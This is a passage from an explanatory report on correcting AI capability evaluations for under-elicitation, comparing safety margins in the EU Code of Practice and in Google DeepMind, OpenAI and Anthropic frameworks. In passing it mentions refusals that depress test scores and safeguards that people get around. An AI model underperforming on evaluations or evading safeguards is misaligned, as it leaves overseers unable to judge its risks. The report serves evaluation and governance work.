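The chemists O'Donnell and Hibbert (2005), in *Treatment of bias in estimating measurement uncertainty*, simulated all sensible combinations of correcting a result for bias and enlarging its uncertainty to allow for it. They ran 125,000 iterations for a range of bias values, using Latin hypercube sampling to spread the simulated inputs evenly over their possible ranges. They then counted how often each procedure's interval contained the true value.

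Estimating the bias and always correcting for it was consistently the best strategy, whatever the size of the bias. This included biases too small to be statistically significant, which an analyst might be tempted to ignore. Among the rules that enlarge the uncertainty for a significant bias, the best was

k × u_c + |δ|

where k is the coverage factor, u_c is the combined standard uncertainty and |δ| is the size of the estimated bias.

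In the running example, with the half-normal shortfall and k = 2, the interval after correction extends 14.2 points above the observed score and 4.6 below it. The enlarged interval extends 14.2 points in both directions.

| Procedure | Highest score that clears | Lowest score that flags |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, then use k = 2 | 35.8 | 54.6 |
| Leave uncorrected and enlarge | 35.8 | 64.2 |

Again, the choice does not affect clearing but moves the flagging limit by almost 10 points. This happens because adding the bias to the half-width puts the upper end exactly where a correction would, and the rule then puts the lower end the same distance below the score.

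O'Donnell and Hibbert scored the procedures on coverage, not on the consequences of wrong decisions, and their analyst estimates the bias from measurements. An AI evaluator who assumes a mean shortfall of 4.8 points has weaker grounds for the correction, so the result applies most directly to an evaluator who has measured the shortfall with paired runs.

### Safety margins in the EU Code of Practice

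AI developers already make threshold decisions under their own policies and under regulation. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve developers' policies and lists capability thresholds as a common element. A capability threshold is the level at which a capability would pose a severe risk and require new safeguards.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code covers the most advanced models. Developers who sign it must define measurable risk tiers based on a model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They may release a model only if they determine, with a safety margin, that its risks are acceptable.

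The margin has to allow for three kinds of uncertainty:

- changes in the source of the risk, such as improvements in capability after the test
- limits of the risk assessment, for which the Code's examples are "under-elicitation of model evaluations or historical accuracy of similar assessments"
- safeguards that turn out to be weaker than expected, for example because someone gets around them

JCGM calls this guarded acceptance. The developer has to show with a margin that the risk is acceptable, but the Code does not require a matching margin before a developer concludes that a model has reached a tier. A one-sided allowance therefore fits the Code's text better than symmetric widening.

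A developer could also use historical accuracy to set the margin, by recording the gap between each model's original test score and the best score anyone later got from the same model on the same tasks. Those gaps would provide a distribution for the next model's shortfall, although models can keep improving with new tools long after release.

Developers also have to limit the shortfall itself. Their elicitation must be at least state of the art and match both what relevant malicious users could do and the tools and scaffolding the model is likely to have in use. Evaluation teams need enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that could artificially lower the results. The safety margin covers whatever shortfall remains.

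The Code does not specify a distribution for that remainder or require a coverage interval. A developer may express its risk estimate as a score, matrix or probability distribution, or in another adequate format, and the estimate may be entirely qualitative. The developer's report to the EU's AI Office must include details of the safety margin and describe how the developer elicited the model's abilities. A report that gives the half-normal distribution and the 95% upper limit would meet these reporting requirements, but so could one that only explains in words why the margin is large enough.

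Under a further rule, a developer can use a lighter process for a new model that resembles an older one if, among other conditions, its benchmark scores are no higher than those of a reference model that already counts as safe, within a negligible margin of error. The European Commission text adds that developers must allow for measurement errors with a "sufficiently wide safety margin". Both models' scores may fall short of the models' true capabilities, so the error in this two-system comparison can go either way. Equal scores are therefore weak evidence that the new model is no more capable than the reference model.

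### Google DeepMind's safety buffer

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could, without safeguards, pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company also sets lower "alert thresholds", which are meant to give a warning if a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level and prepares a response.

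The distance between the two levels works like a guard band, and the company calls it a "safety buffer", but its stated purpose is to allow for progress between assessments. If models improve too quickly for the buffer to remain adequate, the company may test more often or change the alert thresholds. A 10-point buffer that allows for six months of progress can't also cover a 10-point shortfall in today's score. The two allowances would have to be added together, like the separate limits for b and chance error.

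Google DeepMind addresses under-elicitation mainly through test design. It tries to give models suitable scaffolding and computing resources, and it calls for conservative evaluations because it accepts that outsiders may put much more effort into eliciting capabilities than its own testers do. The exception is machine-learning research, where it doesn't expect other groups to put in significantly more effort than it does. For that capability, it may also use evidence of how much its models speed up its own work.

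That exception is reasonable where outsiders are concerned, but it doesn't show that the company's own use draws out everything a model can do. The framework's risk assessment process doesn't specify the size of the safety buffer, a probability distribution, or a coverage interval. According to the framework, the assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

The framework is version 3.1, from April 2026. Google DeepMind's web page about the policy, *The Frontier Safety Framework*, listed it as the latest version in July.

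### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI uses its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to track capabilities that could create new risks of severe harm. In May 2026, the company added a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has sections on risk tiers and on deciding whether a risk is acceptable. According to OpenAI's announcement, this document applies parts of the company's existing approach to specific regulatory obligations. In August, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

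A decision from the same month shows why the difference between clearing and flagging matters. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes preliminary evidence that the company's upcoming model Astra "may meet" the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and gives this as one reason OpenAI's work on stronger monitoring and containment is urgent. The company could no longer treat Astra as safely below the threshold, but it had not yet shown that the model was above it, so a rule that required flagging first would have made the company wait.

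Anthropic has also replaced the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that METR compared (2.2). Version 3.0, a comprehensive rewrite, took effect in February 2026, so the old version is no guide to how Anthropic now allows for under-elicitation. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework may soon be equally out of date.

Without a stated distribution or interval, outsiders can't easily compare two developers' margins. Under the EU Code, one developer could assume a half-normal shortfall with σ = 6 and keep a margin of 13 points below the threshold. Another could assume σ = 12 and keep 24 points. Both could describe their margins as appropriate, but a system that scored 30 would be cleared under the first developer's margin and not under the second's.
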